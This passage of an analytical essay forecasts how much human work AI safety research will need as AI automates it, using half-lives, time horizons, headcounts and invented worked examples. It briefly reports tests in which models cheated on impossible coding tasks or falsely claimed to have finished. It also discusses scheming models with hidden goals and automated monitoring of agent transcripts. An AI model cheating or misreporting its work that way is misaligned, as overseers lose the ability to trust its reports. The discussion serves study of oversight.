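Both new problems also came with a way to score answers. Burns and colleagues published the score along with the problem, and the researchers who hid an objective in a model knew the answer. Many of the older failures got usable benchmarks only later. For deception, one of the benchmarks Chen and colleagues mention dates from 2025, so agents were working on the problem within about two years of its release. Detecting changed data is also an old problem, but the agents had to decide for themselves what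 would count as a good answer, and they failed. To separate the effect of novelty from the effect of measurability, a forecaster would need a new problem without a score, and none of these cases is one.

The published costs don't show how much human labor the research took. The $18,000 for the nine agents paid for computing and model use, and the $4 an hour in the later study paid only for inference. Neither figure includes the hours people spent building the tests, checking for cheating and deciding whether to believe the results, so a forecaster who treated either one as the full cost of the research would underestimate it.

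## Estimating how long people will keep the work

The half-life of human work is the time it takes for the hours people spend on a task to fall to half of what they were when the task appeared. How easily people can check the result is a better starting point for estimating this half-life than the problem's novelty, which is a poor guide. Agents have made progress on both old and new problems when the results had a score, and they failed on an old problem that had no score.

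### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

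Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. It is hard to specify what a bus looks like in a photograph, but people recognize one at a glance, and developers can train a model on their answers. In a hard-to-supervise task, human judgment is also systematically flawed. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed, without evidence, that light traveled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

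One of the two main examples Bowkis and colleagues give from alignment research is choosing what to measure. Researchers can't put a powerful system where it could cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the powerful system.

The other example is combining correlated evidence. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model is scheming, meaning it pursues a hidden objective. Ten studies then each find evidence that halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:4,096, a probability of about 0.02%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, together they may provide no more evidence than one study, and the odds fall only to 1:8, a probability of about 11%. A laboratory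 that treated them as independent could then underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 400, even if each study were sound.

Some of these connections are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others are unknown, and agents add more of these because copies of one model share the same training.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such tasks to get harder as models improve. More capable agents design more elaborate experiments, which people find harder to evaluate. More capable models also have more ways to misbehave, so researchers have to test for more properties. Training on human approval can make this worse, because it removes only the mistakes people notice.

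This is an argument rather than a measurement, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, an advantage nobody has on a hard-to-supervise task.

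### The cost of checking

Esposito and Zhang's formula treats reviewing and correcting AI work as one quantity. Separating the two shows how human hours depend on the agents' success rate, provided that people spot every mistake. Suppose agents attempt every instance of a task and succeed in a fraction *p* of them. People check each result, which takes a fraction *v* of the time the task used to take, and redo the failures themselves. The fraction of the original human hours that remains is:

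hours remaining = v + (1 − p)

If agents succeed 80% of the time, people still work 30% of the original hours when checking takes 10% of the original time, and 70% when it takes 50%. Human hours fall to half only if checking takes 30% of the original time or less. If checking takes more than half the original time, human hours stay above half even if agents never fail.

These figures assume that the laboratory wants the same number of results as before. If agents produce ten times as many, and checking each one takes a tenth of the time people once took to produce it, checking alone takes as many hours as the original work did. The laboratory could hire more reviewers or check only a sample. Bowkis and colleagues worry that it will instead press its reviewers to work faster, and that they will miss more mistakes as a result.

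### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical alignment research. Experiments constrain what researchers can believe, and alignment researchers have unusually good access to what they study. They can examine a model's behavior and internal workings at computer speed, while biologists must wait for slow physical processes. Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating AI work, since difficulty evaluating it holds back automation in other fields too. If he is right, people may not keep the work of running and interpreting experiments for long.

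He has more doubts about conceptual research, where people think and argue but never get to see the answer. He defines conceptual research by how people evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein's work on relativity doesn't count, because others could test it with experiments and mathematics. A conceptual question can therefore become an empirical one. For example, researchers once had to debate in theory whether models might deceive their developers, but can now test some of those ideas on real models. People could lose work quickly after such a change.

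In 2025, Carlsmith already considered AI systems better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But in METR's November 2026 tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

Carlsmith proposes using automated empirical research to improve how people check conceptual research. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people spot the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods of this kind will be enough. Breaking a hard judgment into smaller ones still leaves some that experts disagree about, and existing methods have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated.

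They disagree partly because they have different goals. Carlsmith asks how to get research as good as that of top human experts, while Bowkis and colleagues want reliable safety assessments for systems of any power. Both accept that a laboratory might not get a second chance after relying on a badly flawed assessment. The open question is whether methods that work on planted mistakes also work on mistakes nobody knows about.

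### Three reasons people keep a task

People may keep a task because AI can't do it, because nobody can trust AI's results, or because a rule requires a person to do it. A forecaster should record which reason applies, since each stops applying under different conditions.

A laboratory that employs people because AI can't do the task may stop when a better model comes out, but a better model may not be enough if the laboratory doesn't trust AI to do the work. Carlsmith distinguishes AI that matches top alignment researchers from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research sound and safe. He thinks human supervision could still matter even if AI researchers were far better than people. It wouldn't necessarily take many hours, because people could watch the research and step in only when they found a problem.

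Society can also reserve work for people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) calls such positions "nostalgic jobs" and gives priests and judges as examples. A comparable rule might require a person to sign every safety report. If a laboratory publishes six reports a year and the signer spends an eight-hour day reading each, the rule creates 48 hours of work a year. If the signer must also reproduce the main results, at 200 hours per report, the rule creates another 1,200 hours, or two-thirds of an FTE. This work would continue until somebody changed the rule, however good the models became.

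A rule may preserve people's working hours without ensuring that they still exercise their own judgment. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a judge who has to decide on bail after an AI system has labeled the defendant "high-risk", and asks whether the judge would ever go against the label.

A forecaster could find out which reason applies by having experts grade work by people and by AI without knowing which is which. If the AI work is as good and the employer still pays people, the reason is probably trust or a rule. This test is least reliable for tasks that are hard to supervise, because the graders' judgment of them is flawed.

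Outsiders also can't always tell why a company still relies on its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR learned during its assessment of Anthropic that research there advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. There were signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The staff may have kept the work because the models couldn't do it, because nobody trusted the results, or both.

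### A rough date from time horizons

When people keep a task only because AI can't do it, a forecaster can make a rough estimate from time horizons:

months until automation = doubling time × log₂(task length / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of times the horizon has to double to reach the length of the task. In May 2026, METR put the leading 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours, and its original chart showed the horizon doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a 40-hour task after 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months, and a 160-hour task after 5.7 doublings, or about 23 months. People would therefore keep the longer task for only about eight more months, even though it is four times as long.

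The results depend heavily on both inputs. Naam calculated an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and argues that this horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

| 80% horizon at the start | Doubling time | 40-hour task | 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours in May 2026 | 3 months | April 2027 | October 2027 |
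| 3.1 hours in May 2026 | 4 months | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| 3.1 hours in May 2026 | 7 months | July 2028 | September 2029 |
| 16 minutes in October 2026 | 4 months | March 2029 | November 2029 |
| 16 minutes in October 2026 | 7 months | January 2031 | March 2032 |

The dates for a 40-hour task span almost four years. The first and last rows would lead someone planning a two-year training program to opposite conclusions, so a forecast should include the range, not only the four-month case.

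METR's work at Anthropic gives some reason to expect fast progress to continue. According to Infobae, METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the improvement.

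The rule treats every doubling as equally hard. In Fithian's data this is roughly true above 30 minutes, which supports using the rule from a starting point of 3.1 hours. Doublings just below 30 minutes are easier, so the first doubling from Naam's 16 minutes might come quickly. From either starting point, the rule extrapolates to tasks longer than almost any that METR has timed people doing.

Reaching the 80% horizon also doesn't mean reaching the half-life of human work, because people still have to check the results and redo the fifth that are wrong.

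### Why the calculation fails for hard-to-supervise tasks

Measuring an agent's time horizon requires a way to tell success from failure. If the graders are systematically wrong, an 80% success rate may mean only that the agent convinces them 80% of the time. Developers can train agents on similar tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't confirm this unless they can grade the real task.

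The length of a task is also a poor guide to how hard it is to supervise. A researcher might need only a day to decide whether ten studies share a hidden assumption. By the calculation, agents would automate that task less than six months after May 2026, even though a laboratory might have no way of knowing whether an agent's answer was right.

Moreover, the calculation assumes that the task stays the same. If tasks grow as models improve, AI has to catch up with a moving target. Suppose the horizon doubles every *d* months and the length of the task doubles every *g* months:

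months until automation = log₂(task length / current horizon) / (1/d − 1/g)

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months and the length of a task doubles every eight, a task that now takes 40 hours will be automated in about 30 months, instead of the 15 it would take if its length stayed fixed. If both double every four months, AI never catches up. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect alignment tasks to get longer but don't estimate how fast, so a forecaster would have to guess *g* or measure how the hours a task takes change from one model to the next.

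People may still not keep hard-to-supervise tasks for long. They would spend fewer hours on these tasks if a laboratory wrongly accepted an agent's safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues also describe a later stage of automation in which agents propose new lines of research and increasingly assemble the safety assessments, while people evaluate the results much as a funding body evaluates the research it has paid for. Evaluating the results would probably take far fewer hours than doing the research. The half-life of such work is therefore very uncertain, and a forecaster would be mistaken to simply enter a high number.

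### Africa's forecasts by type of research

Another method is to ask a specialist for dates. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives separate forecasts, made in March 2026, for four types of alignment research.

| Type of work | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly full automation between September 2026 and March 2027 |
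| Open-ended technical work | Designing a test for a particular capability | Week-long empirical tasks by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle |
| Formalization | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | About a twofold improvement from AI help, and no larger change before September 2027 |
| Strategic judgment | Deciding which research directions to pursue | No substantial automation before September 2027, and probably the last to go |

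Africa's date for week-long tasks is close to August 2027, when the time-horizon rule reaches a 40-hour task, but the agreement is partly accidental. He started from a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, which he suspected was too high, and a doubling time of 129 days, and got a horizon of four to five days by April 2027. That result assumes 24-hour days. METR counts working time, so 100 to 120 hours is two and a half to three working weeks. On Africa's inputs, the 50% horizon would have reached a 40-hour week in September 2026, about 11 months before the August 2027 date, which is for 80% success.

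Early evidence on the first two rows is mixed. OpenAI's agents completed 43% of infrastructure assignments, which is well below nearly full automation, although Africa's window for that runs until March 2027. The evaluations that models designed for METR were poor, which fits his expectation that open-ended work would take longer to automate. He also thinks mathematical and theoretical work may lag behind empirical work by 6 to 12 months.

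The forecasts for formalization and judgment are harder to turn into half-lives. If AI help doubled the speed of formalization and laboratories wanted the same amount of it, human hours would fall by half. But Africa expects people who can choose and define problems to become more valuable as execution gets cheaper, so laboratories might pay for as many hours as before, or more. He advises funders to stop paying for people who only implement other people's ideas. A forecast of no major change within 18 months also sets only a minimum, so the work could last two years or twenty.

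Africa based these forecasts partly on what people at AI companies had told him, and he calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin. He also names developments that could overturn the forecasts, such as a new way to check claims about alignment, which would speed up feedback and make formalization more like ordinary technical work.

Novelty has a small role in his account. He lists five properties that determine how fast AI automates a task: how easily people can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields it combines. A new problem is likely to have little training data, which could keep the work with people for longer. Carlsmith likewise counts the shortage of examples and experts as an obstacle to automating alignment research. But novelty didn't prevent agents from taking on the problem of training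 a strong model with a weak teacher, which had a score they could improve by trial and error.

### If AI learns new tasks as fast as people do

If AI systems could learn any new task as quickly and cheaply as a person, they could take it over as soon as it appeared. The half-life of human work would be close to zero, and new tasks would not bring displaced workers back into work.

Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion by dividing work into "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than the duties in a job description and never change. On this view, a new job only recombines old atomistic tasks. Writing prompts for AI models, for example, consists of deciding what output is wanted, writing a request, reading the reply and judging whether to try again. People did these things long before such models existed. Checking whether agents have falsified a transcript likewise combines the old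 tasks of reading records, comparing them and deciding whether a discrepancy matters. Once machines can do every component and can combine them, people have no advantage in the new job.

Whether machines ever reach that point depends on how complex human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh assume that machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that this level keeps rising. If there is no limit to the complexity of human tasks and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If the finite capacity of the human brain sets a limit, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse. This takes 5 years in one of their scenarios and 20 in another. Both figures are assumptions, taken from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2023.

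Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. One version of the model treats all research as a bottleneck, so scientific research is automated too. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

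Restrepo explains why people won't necessarily keep bottleneck work just because they are relatively best at it, even though countries gain from trade by specializing in this way. In a field where agents run all the experiments and people judge all the results, growing computing power multiplies the experiments while the amount of judgment stays the same. Soon another experiment is worth very little, and the field gains more by using some of its computing power for judgment.

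### Scarce computing power and human oversight

Under Restrepo's argument, people could still have paid work because computing power is limited, and a person who does a task frees computing for other uses. But the cost of that computing also caps pay. If the computing needed to replace an hour of transcript review costs $30, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than $30 for that hour. The $4 an hour for inference in Chen and colleagues' study would be a much lower cap, but it wasn't the full cost.

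How quickly people lose a task also depends on what is holding automation back. If it is a shortage of computing power, agents take over gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least computing. If nobody yet knows how to automate a task, employment in it drops suddenly once somebody finds out.

Scarce computing power may preserve jobs in safety research for less time than other jobs, such as those in hotels. Restrepo suggests that society might direct its computing power toward critical problems, including reducing existential risks, and leave much of today's other work to people. He also finds that giving science priority can be efficient during the transition.

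Human oversight is a stronger reason to expect some work to remain. In Restrepo's model, enough computing can replace any hour of human work. This may not be true of oversight, because a laboratory that doesn't know whether it can trust an AI overseer won't necessarily find out by running it for longer. Conitzer writes that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". Building the final automated researcher would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to do it well without knowing what the system would face. He considers human involvement essential to good judgment, partly because leading models have recently failed in ways that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated.

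Conitzer is less sure that people can stay involved. AI research may move too fast or become too complex for them, and they may approve a step they don't understand because an AI system argues that it is safe. He says that, in the extreme case, asking for human feedback would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

We can't infer from the need for oversight how many hours of it anyone will pay for. If a laboratory's agents propose 1,000 steps a day and a person needs an hour to assess each one, the laboratory needs 125 reviewers working eight hours a day. It could hire them, slow the research to suit a smaller team, or let agents approve most of the steps.

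## Calculating workforce demand and the errors that miscounting causes

A forecast of safety research jobs starts from the number of people who already do the work. It then adds the work that more capable models create and subtracts the work that AI takes over. Only the starting number has a published estimate, and that estimate could be wrong by several hundred people.

### Headcounts in 2022 and 2025

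McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety, up from his 2022 estimate of about 300. He put non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, at another 500. For the technical figure, he listed 70 organizations with their founding years and guessed the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research. Three had closed in 2024, and his guesses for the other 67 totaled 604 FTEs.

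The list omits people who spend only some of their time on safety, and McAleese acknowledges that AI companies may have many of them. It also omits university researchers outside the groups he listed. He estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, though one commenter thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That could mean 300 people, compared with McAleese's 90, but she may define safety more broadly.

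Another commenter noticed that McAleese had also raised his estimates for past years. In 2022 he thought fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but his 2025 data put the number above 100. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, the true current number could be 50–100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

McAleese replied that he had added organizations but had also changed his method. In 2022 he assumed that each organization began with one FTE and grew steadily. In 2025 he gave each organization its current size for every year since its founding, so DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety FTEs as far back as 2010. This inflates the past figures, which weakens the commenter's argument.

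The change also makes the field's growth hard to measure. The count rose from 300 to 604 FTEs in three years, or 26% a year, but some of that increase comes from the longer list. The organizations on the 2025 list that existed in 2022 have 386 FTEs at the sizes McAleese gives them, and growth from 386 to 604 is 16% a year. That rate is probably too low, since many of those organizations were smaller in 2022. McAleese's fitted curve gives 21%. Extrapolating at that rate gives about 730 technical FTEs in 2026.

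### From tasks to human hours

To estimate the work that a capability jump adds, a forecaster can list the tasks in each research line and add up the hours:

human hours = sum over tasks of (volume × hours per unit × human share)

Volume is the number of units, such as transcripts or tests, that someone will pay for in a year. Hours per unit is the time a person would need to produce one unit without AI. The human share is the fraction of those hours that people still work, including any time spent checking AI output.

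The following numbers for one research line are invented. Its volumes stay the same for two years while AI takes over part of the work.

| Task | Volume per year | Hours per unit | Human hours at first | Human share after two years | Human hours after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing transcripts | 4,000 | 3 | 12,000 | 25% | 3,000 |
| Building tests | 50 | 80 | 4,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
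| Judging the evidence for a report | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 100% | 2,000 |
| Total | | | 18,000 (10 FTEs) | | 7,000 (3.9 FTEs) |

If the laboratory wants three times as many transcripts reviewed by then, people spend 9,000 hours on review instead of 3,000, and the line needs 7.2 FTEs instead of 3.9. A forecaster therefore can't predict how fast jobs will disappear from the falling human share alone.

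The half-life of human work measures how quickly total human hours fall, so it already includes changes in volume and hours per unit. A forecaster who estimates a half-life from past hours and then applies a falling human share counts the same automation twice. If hours have fallen by half and the human share is also half, the forecast will be a quarter of the original hours instead of half.

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* uses a similar sum to estimate how exposed an occupation is to AI agents. For each task, it multiplies the task's importance by AI's ability to do it, by how well agents can handle it within the normal workflow, and by how widely employers have adopted them. It lowers the workflow factor by 30% if someone must take legal responsibility for the result and by 20% if the task involves emergencies or unusual judgments. It models adoption as an S-shaped curve.

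For safety research, the weak point of this approach is that it gives adoption the same value for every task in a given region and year. A forecaster needs to know whether AI will take over transcript review before it takes over judging evidence, and a single curve can't show that. The paper also calibrates its values to outside surveys and benchmarks rather than estimating them from what happened to workers. When a formula multiplies uncertain inputs, their errors can multiply too. If volume, hours per unit and human share are each 50% too high, the forecast will be about 3.4 times the correct figure.

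### An invented capability jump

Suppose a new generation of models brings four conceptually new research lines and six renamed ones. Each new line requires 15 FTEs at first, with a half-life of six months. Each renamed line requires 10 FTEs more than before, with a half-life of two years. All of these numbers are invented, and funders pay for all the work. After *t* months, the added demand is:

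added FTEs = (4 × 15) × 2^(−t/6) + (6 × 10) × 2^(−t/24)

Both groups start at 60 FTEs, for a total of 120. After two years, the new lines have gone through four half-lives and need 3.75 FTEs, while the renamed lines have gone through one and need 30. The total is 33.75.

The table compares this calculation with four simpler ones. An FTE-year is one person's full-time work for a year.

| Method | FTEs at the start | After one year | After two years | FTE-years over two years |
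|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all ten lines, with their own half-lives | 120 | 57.4 | 33.75 | 127 |
| Count only the new lines, as permanent | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Count only the new lines, with their half-life | 60 | 15 | 3.75 | 41 |
| Count all ten lines as permanent | 120 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Give all ten lines the new lines' half-life | 120 | 30 | 7.5 | 81 |

A forecaster who counts only the new lines and treats them as permanent starts with half the true figure. The forecast is right by coincidence after about 11 months, but by two years it is 78% too high. It starts too low because it leaves out the renamed lines, and it later becomes too high because it ignores automation, an error that grows with time.

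Over the two years, the two errors almost cancel. The forecaster expects 120 FTE-years of work, and the true total is 127. But a funder who relied on this forecast would budget for 60 FTE-years each year, although the lines need 83 in the first and 44 in the second. A training program whose students finish in two years would expect 60 jobs and find about 34.

Counting all ten lines as permanent gives the right demand on the first day but a figure about 3.6 times too high after two years. A forecaster who carefully lists every problem, including every renamed one, can therefore still overestimate demand by ignoring how long people will keep doing the work.

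The example assumes that renamed lines last longer, but the evidence doesn't establish this. If the half-lives were swapped, the total would still be 120 FTEs at the start and 33.75 after two years, because both groups start at the same size. New lines would then account for 30 of the 33.75, so leaving out the renamed ones would miss only 3.75 FTEs at that point. The error from counting only new problems therefore depends on how long the renamed ones last.

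### Which assumptions matter most

Halving or doubling one assumption at a time shows where better data would help.

| Changed assumption | FTEs after one year | FTEs after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 33.8 |
| New lines have a half-life of 3 months | 46.2 | 30.2 |
| New lines have a half-life of 12 months | 72.4 | 45.0 |
| Renamed lines have a half-life of 1 year | 45.0 | 18.8 |
| Renamed lines have a half-life of 4 years | 65.5 | 46.2 |
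| Renamed lines start at 5 FTEs each | 36.2 | 18.8 |
| Renamed lines start at 20 FTEs each | 99.9 | 63.8 |

The half-life of new lines has a larger effect than that of renamed lines after one year, but a smaller one after two. The initial size of the renamed lines matters more than either half-life. Someone planning two years ahead should therefore put the most effort into estimating how many hours the renamed lines will add and how long people will keep working on them.

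An average half-life can also mislead. Suppose three of the four new lines have a half-life of two months and the fourth has one of 18 months. The average is still six months, but after two years the new lines need about 6 FTEs instead of 3.75, almost all of them on the fourth line. The longer the forecast period, the more the forecast depends on the few lines that last longest.

A half-life also assumes a gradual decline. If people instead kept all the work on the renamed lines for 35 months and then lost it at once, those lines would require the same total hours of work, but after two years they would still need 60 FTEs instead of 30. A sudden loss is more likely if nobody yet knows how to automate a task than if computing power is scarce.

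Limited funding can keep demand below all of these figures. If employers and funders will pay for only 80 additional FTEs, labor demand starts at 80, although the problems require 120. The limit no longer reduces demand after about six months, when the work left for people falls to 80 FTEs.

Finally, the forecaster has to combine the added work with the existing headcount. McAleese's 21% annual growth rate already reflects jobs that earlier capability jumps created, so adding 120 FTEs to the 730 or so that his trend gives for 2026 would count some of the same growth twice. Starting from the 604 FTEs and estimating the field's gains and losses separately is safer.

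The losses could easily be larger than the gains. If the work of those 604 people had a half-life of four years (another invented figure), 427 FTEs of it would remain after two years. Adding the 33.75 from the new and renamed lines would give about 461, while McAleese's trend would give 884 for the same date. Neither total is a prediction, but the gap between them is far larger than any difference that sorting the ten research lines another way would make.

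### People who change labels

Suppose a laboratory reassigns 150 product engineers to safety, equal to a quarter of McAleese's technical headcount. If all 150 do new safety work full time, labor demand in the field rises by 150 FTEs. But if 60 were already securing the systems that safety researchers use, and only their team's name changes, the true increase is 90. A forecaster who counts all 150 overstates the increase by two-thirds.

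The engineers may also return to product work. If they do so after three months, they supply 37.5 FTE-years. Someone who counts them during those three months and assumes they will stay all year gets four times that number.

Even when the increase is real, it may not help people looking for jobs. The laboratory filled the posts from its own staff, so a training program that expected 150 openings would find none. OpenAI's documented safety work grew partly through internal moves like these in 2026. A forecast should therefore separate the hours that current staff can supply from those that require hiring.

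### Vacancies, need and funded posts

Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Talent Supply/Demand Gap Model* estimates that 30–50% of positions in the field, or 300–800 roles, are unfilled, and that training programs produce 220–450 researchers a year when the field needs 500–1,500. The wiki contains machine-written summaries, so these figures are weak evidence of either quantity, but they show how easily a forecaster can confuse vacancies with need.

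Suppose the field has 600 funded posts, of which 60 are vacant, and its leaders say they could use another 400 researchers if they had the money. Labor demand is 600. Counting only the people at work gives 540, which is 10% too low. Adding the vacancies to the 600 gives 660, which counts them twice. Adding the unfunded 400 to the 600 gives 1,000, which is 67% too high.

Counting job advertisements can overstate or understate growth in demand. If 15% of the 540 people at work leave every year, employers will advertise 81 posts a year to replace them, even if demand doesn't grow. The count can also be too low, because one advertisement may cover several posts.

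### Research lines that disappear

A list of research lines drawn up today will probably miss those that have already ended, which makes the work seem to last longer than it does. Suppose ten lines began two years ago with 10 FTEs each. Six have since disappeared, and the other four have 8 FTEs each. A forecaster who finds only those four will calculate a half-life of just over six years, because they have kept 80% of their staff. But all ten lines together went from 100 FTEs to 32, a half-life of about 15 months, or roughly a fifth of the forecaster's estimate.

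Omitting organizations also distorts growth estimates. McAleese's list includes the three organizations that closed in 2024, which together had 25 FTEs. If every organization is counted at its current size, the list shows growth of 56% since 2022, but it would show 67% without those three. He may have missed others that closed before he began compiling the list.

A forecaster needs to know how many people work on each line of research, as well as what the lines are. Dividing the workforce equally among them repeats the mistake in the census data, where imputation put one in three workers in new job titles and a direct count found fewer than one in five.

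### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The human share is the hardest input to find. In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index measures how much of Anthropic's AI research and development its Claude models do, and it rates tasks on a scale from Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

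According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. It rated 26% of the work AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5.

A forecaster has to guess how much human time remains at each level, because none of these percentages measures it. The 26% doesn't mean that people lost 26% of their hours, since they still supervise that work and may also spend less time on work at AL3.

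| | Share of work | Low guess for human share | High guess for human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL4 | 26% | 10% | 30% |
| AL3 | 64% | 50% | 80% |
| Below AL3 | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| All work | 100% | 44% | 69% |

The guesses are invented, and the table treats "more than 90%" as exactly 90%. Even with these simplifications, the same index could mean that people work 44% or 69% of the original hours. The true range is probably wider, because the published figures don't show whether a month-long task counts more than an hour-long one.

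Anthropic reports these figures about itself, and other companies have no agreed method for producing comparable ones. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. If a model overestimates its own contribution, the human share will look too low.

The index also covers all of Anthropic's AI research, and safety research could differ in either direction. Anthropic says some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, which suggests a higher human share. But in one week of July, safety work received about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research, compared with about 6% of the computing power for all AI research, which might mean agents do a disproportionate amount of safety work. This evidence is weak because it covers only one week and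 computing power doesn't measure hours of work.

### A large volume with few human hours

Anthropic released more useful figures about one safety task, monitoring its own agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Each week, software flags roughly 100,000 of their transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

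If people read all 100,000 at ten minutes each, the work would take 481 FTEs, which is most of McAleese's technical headcount. Reading only the 50 takes about a quarter of one FTE, or 4.3 FTEs if each serious case needs three hours. These figures leave out the people who build and maintain the monitoring software, but they show how badly volume alone can mislead a forecaster, who might predict hundreds of jobs knowing only that the number of suspicious transcripts was growing.

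The number 50 may reflect how many cases people have time to read rather than how many deserve their attention. If so, hiring more reviewers would raise the number, and the human share would depend on Anthropic's budget as well as on what its software can do.

### Staff surveys and shares of code

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for records of their time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR got this figure from informal Slack polls and interviews. A twelvefold gain would cut their hours by 92% only if they produced the same amount as before. They may instead use the time they save to run more experiments, and their estimates may be wrong.

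METR had already criticized Anthropic's use of an earlier survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. In May, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the lack of detail in the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own research had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

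METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast can't provide the human share either, because it measures the company's output rather than how long people work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up research there but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

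Anthropic has better data internally. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR's researchers saw the company's headcounts, surveys broken down by team and spending on AI agents. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside forecasters can't use it.

The share of code that AI writes is public, but it is easy to mistake for the share of human hours that AI replaces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. Suppose researchers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI now writes 80% of that code, but reviewing each piece takes a fifth of the time it took to write. The hours needed for the same work fall by 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 19%. Researchers would still need to work 81% of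 their original hours, whereas someone who made this mistake would estimate 20%.

Work other than coding also limits how much AI can speed researchers up. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, one participant considered researchers who spend half their time on tasks other than coding. If each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work, these researchers can at most double their code output, however fast AI writes the code.

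### Checking the forecast a year later

Time records from the laboratories and nonprofits that do the work would provide the best test of a forecast. Before the year begins, the forecaster should publish a prediction for each task, including its volume, the hours per unit and the share done by people. Employers should then use the same categories to record what people did. OpenAI already counts documented workweeks by type of research, so such records are feasible, although a single category for safety and alignment is too broad for this purpose.

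Checking only the total could make a bad forecast look accurate. In the invented example, the forecaster who counted only new lines and treated them as permanent predicted 60 FTEs after one year, which is less than 5% above the correct figure of 57.4. But the forecaster expected all 60 to be on the new lines and none on the renamed lines, when the correct figures are 15 and 42.4.

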